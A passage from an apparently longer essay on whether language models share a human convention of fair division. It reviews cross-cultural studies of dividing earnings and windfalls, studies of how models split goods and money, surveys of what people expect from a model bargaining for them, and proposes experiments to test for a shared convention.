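If two people earn twelve coins in wages and one did two-thirds of the work, equal shares give them six each, but dividing by work gives eight and four. If the person who did less work hasn't eaten for two days, dividing by need might give that person the eight. Two models that both split a windfall equally could be following any of these rules, so their agreement doesn't show that they would divide the wages the same way.

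People disagree about whether a fair share depends on contribution. In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello (2015) had children divide what they had earned together. German children divided it in proportion to what each had produced, while Samburu children in Kenya did not take into account who had produced more.

Who has the money first can also matter. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Chinese participants in the 60-country study by Almås and colleagues were much more likely than Norwegians to let a lucky worker keep the whole bonus. In a follow-up experiment on rewards for children, Chinese five-year-olds accepted inequality from luck almost as readily as Chinese adults did, while Norwegian children hardly accepted it.

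The skew in training text could affect which of these rules a model learns. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in richer countries, and richer people within countries, are more meritocratic. If richer people also write more of the text online, models may learn to reward merit more than most people would.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested models on a harder kind of division. They used judgements from 150 people who imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure, which each pirate valued differently. Participants said whether their own share was acceptable, or whether they would swap it for another pirate's. Seven models answered the same questions and matched the corresponding person's judgement 55% to 67% of the time. The largest and most advanced models did no better than smaller ones. People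 disagreed with each other, so no model could have matched them all. The models came closest to people's judgements when a share was very small or very large.

The models had a stronger preference than people did for envy-free divisions, in which nobody would rather have another person's share. This pattern held when the pirates became siblings, competitors or refugees, so models may share a convention that people only partly share. Han and colleagues did not test divisions based on need or merit.

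*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that models' choices did not match people's preferences and that models failed to use money to even out an unequal division of goods. Some models behaved very differently when they could choose from a list of divisions instead of devising one. A model may therefore fail to apply one rule consistently to the same problem when the form of the question changes.

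### The cost of a mismatch

The averages reported by Barr and colleagues suggest what could happen if players from different societies met. Tsimane responders were unlikely to reject the average Tsimane offer of 27%, but it is well below the average Gusii minimum of 38%. A typical Gusii responder would refuse it, and both players would get nothing. If the Gusii player made the offer instead, the typical 40% would easily satisfy a Tsimane responder, and both players would get their shares.

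Individuals in each group varied around these averages. The standard deviation was 11 points for Tsimane offers and 6 for Gusii minimums. If both follow a bell curve, the minimum exceeds the offer by an average of 11 points, with a standard deviation of √(11² + 6²), or about 12.5, and roughly one Tsimane offer in five would be high enough. Accounting for players being able to offer only whole coins raises this to perhaps one in three, which would still leave most pairs with nothing.

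Models can fail in the same way. In Bin Tareaf's tests, for example, Mistral's threshold was far above Qwen3-8B's average offer.

### What people expect of a model acting for them

People may hold a language model to a different standard from the one they apply to each other, even if the model has learned a human convention. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom how socially appropriate each possible split of £10 would be in a dictator game. The dictator was a person for half of the participants and a language model acting for a person for the other half. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

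Both groups rated the equal split highest, but they considered every gift from £0 to £7 less appropriate when it came from a model. Even the equal split scored about 0.2 points lower on a scale from −1 to 1, so some people may object to letting a model decide at all.

In a second survey, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse offers in the ultimatum game. They thought it equally appropriate to refuse a low offer from a person or from a model, but more appropriate to refuse an offer of more than half if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people consider such an offer unfair to the person the model represents. Participants did not particularly object to a model refusing offers on someone's behalf.

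People may not act on these ratings. In an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues that Niszczota and Antoniou discuss, people refused low offers more often from an AI than from a person, and high offers less often. Both surveys also took place in rich Western countries, as Niszczota and Antoniou acknowledge. The surveys therefore can't show that people elsewhere would rate half as the best split, or would expect the same of a model.

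### How to test for a shared convention

The best case for a shared convention is that developers probably train their models on much of the same text, Chinese and American models lean the same way on moral surveys, and most of the models researchers have tested split a windfall equally. This case doesn't require all people to agree on what is fair. An equal split is also an obvious one to settle on, even for two models with nothing else in common.

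The best argument against models inheriting one fairness convention is that their agreement may not extend much beyond windfalls. Even with windfalls, some small models offer far less than half, and rewording the prompt can change a model's offer a great deal. Wages, rents and inheritances involve work, need or ownership, and there is little evidence that models agree about these. A model bargaining for a client may also have instructions to get as much as it can.

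To find out which case is right, researchers could ask models from several developers to propose divisions and state the lowest share they would accept. They could start with a windfall, then vary how much each side had worked, needed or already owned, repeating each scenario in several wordings and languages. Each model would face copies of itself and other developers' models. If models share a convention, refusals should be no more common between different models than between copies, and the proposed shares should change in the same way as circumstances change. If models share only a habit of halving windfalls, different models should agree easily on windfalls but fail to agree more often than copies do in the other scenarios.

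Agreement between models would still not show that they had inherited the convention from text. To test that, researchers would need to compare models trained mainly on text from different societies, before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. If models learn local conventions from text, these models should divide money differently before that training. If they agree only afterwards, the convention comes from the developers.
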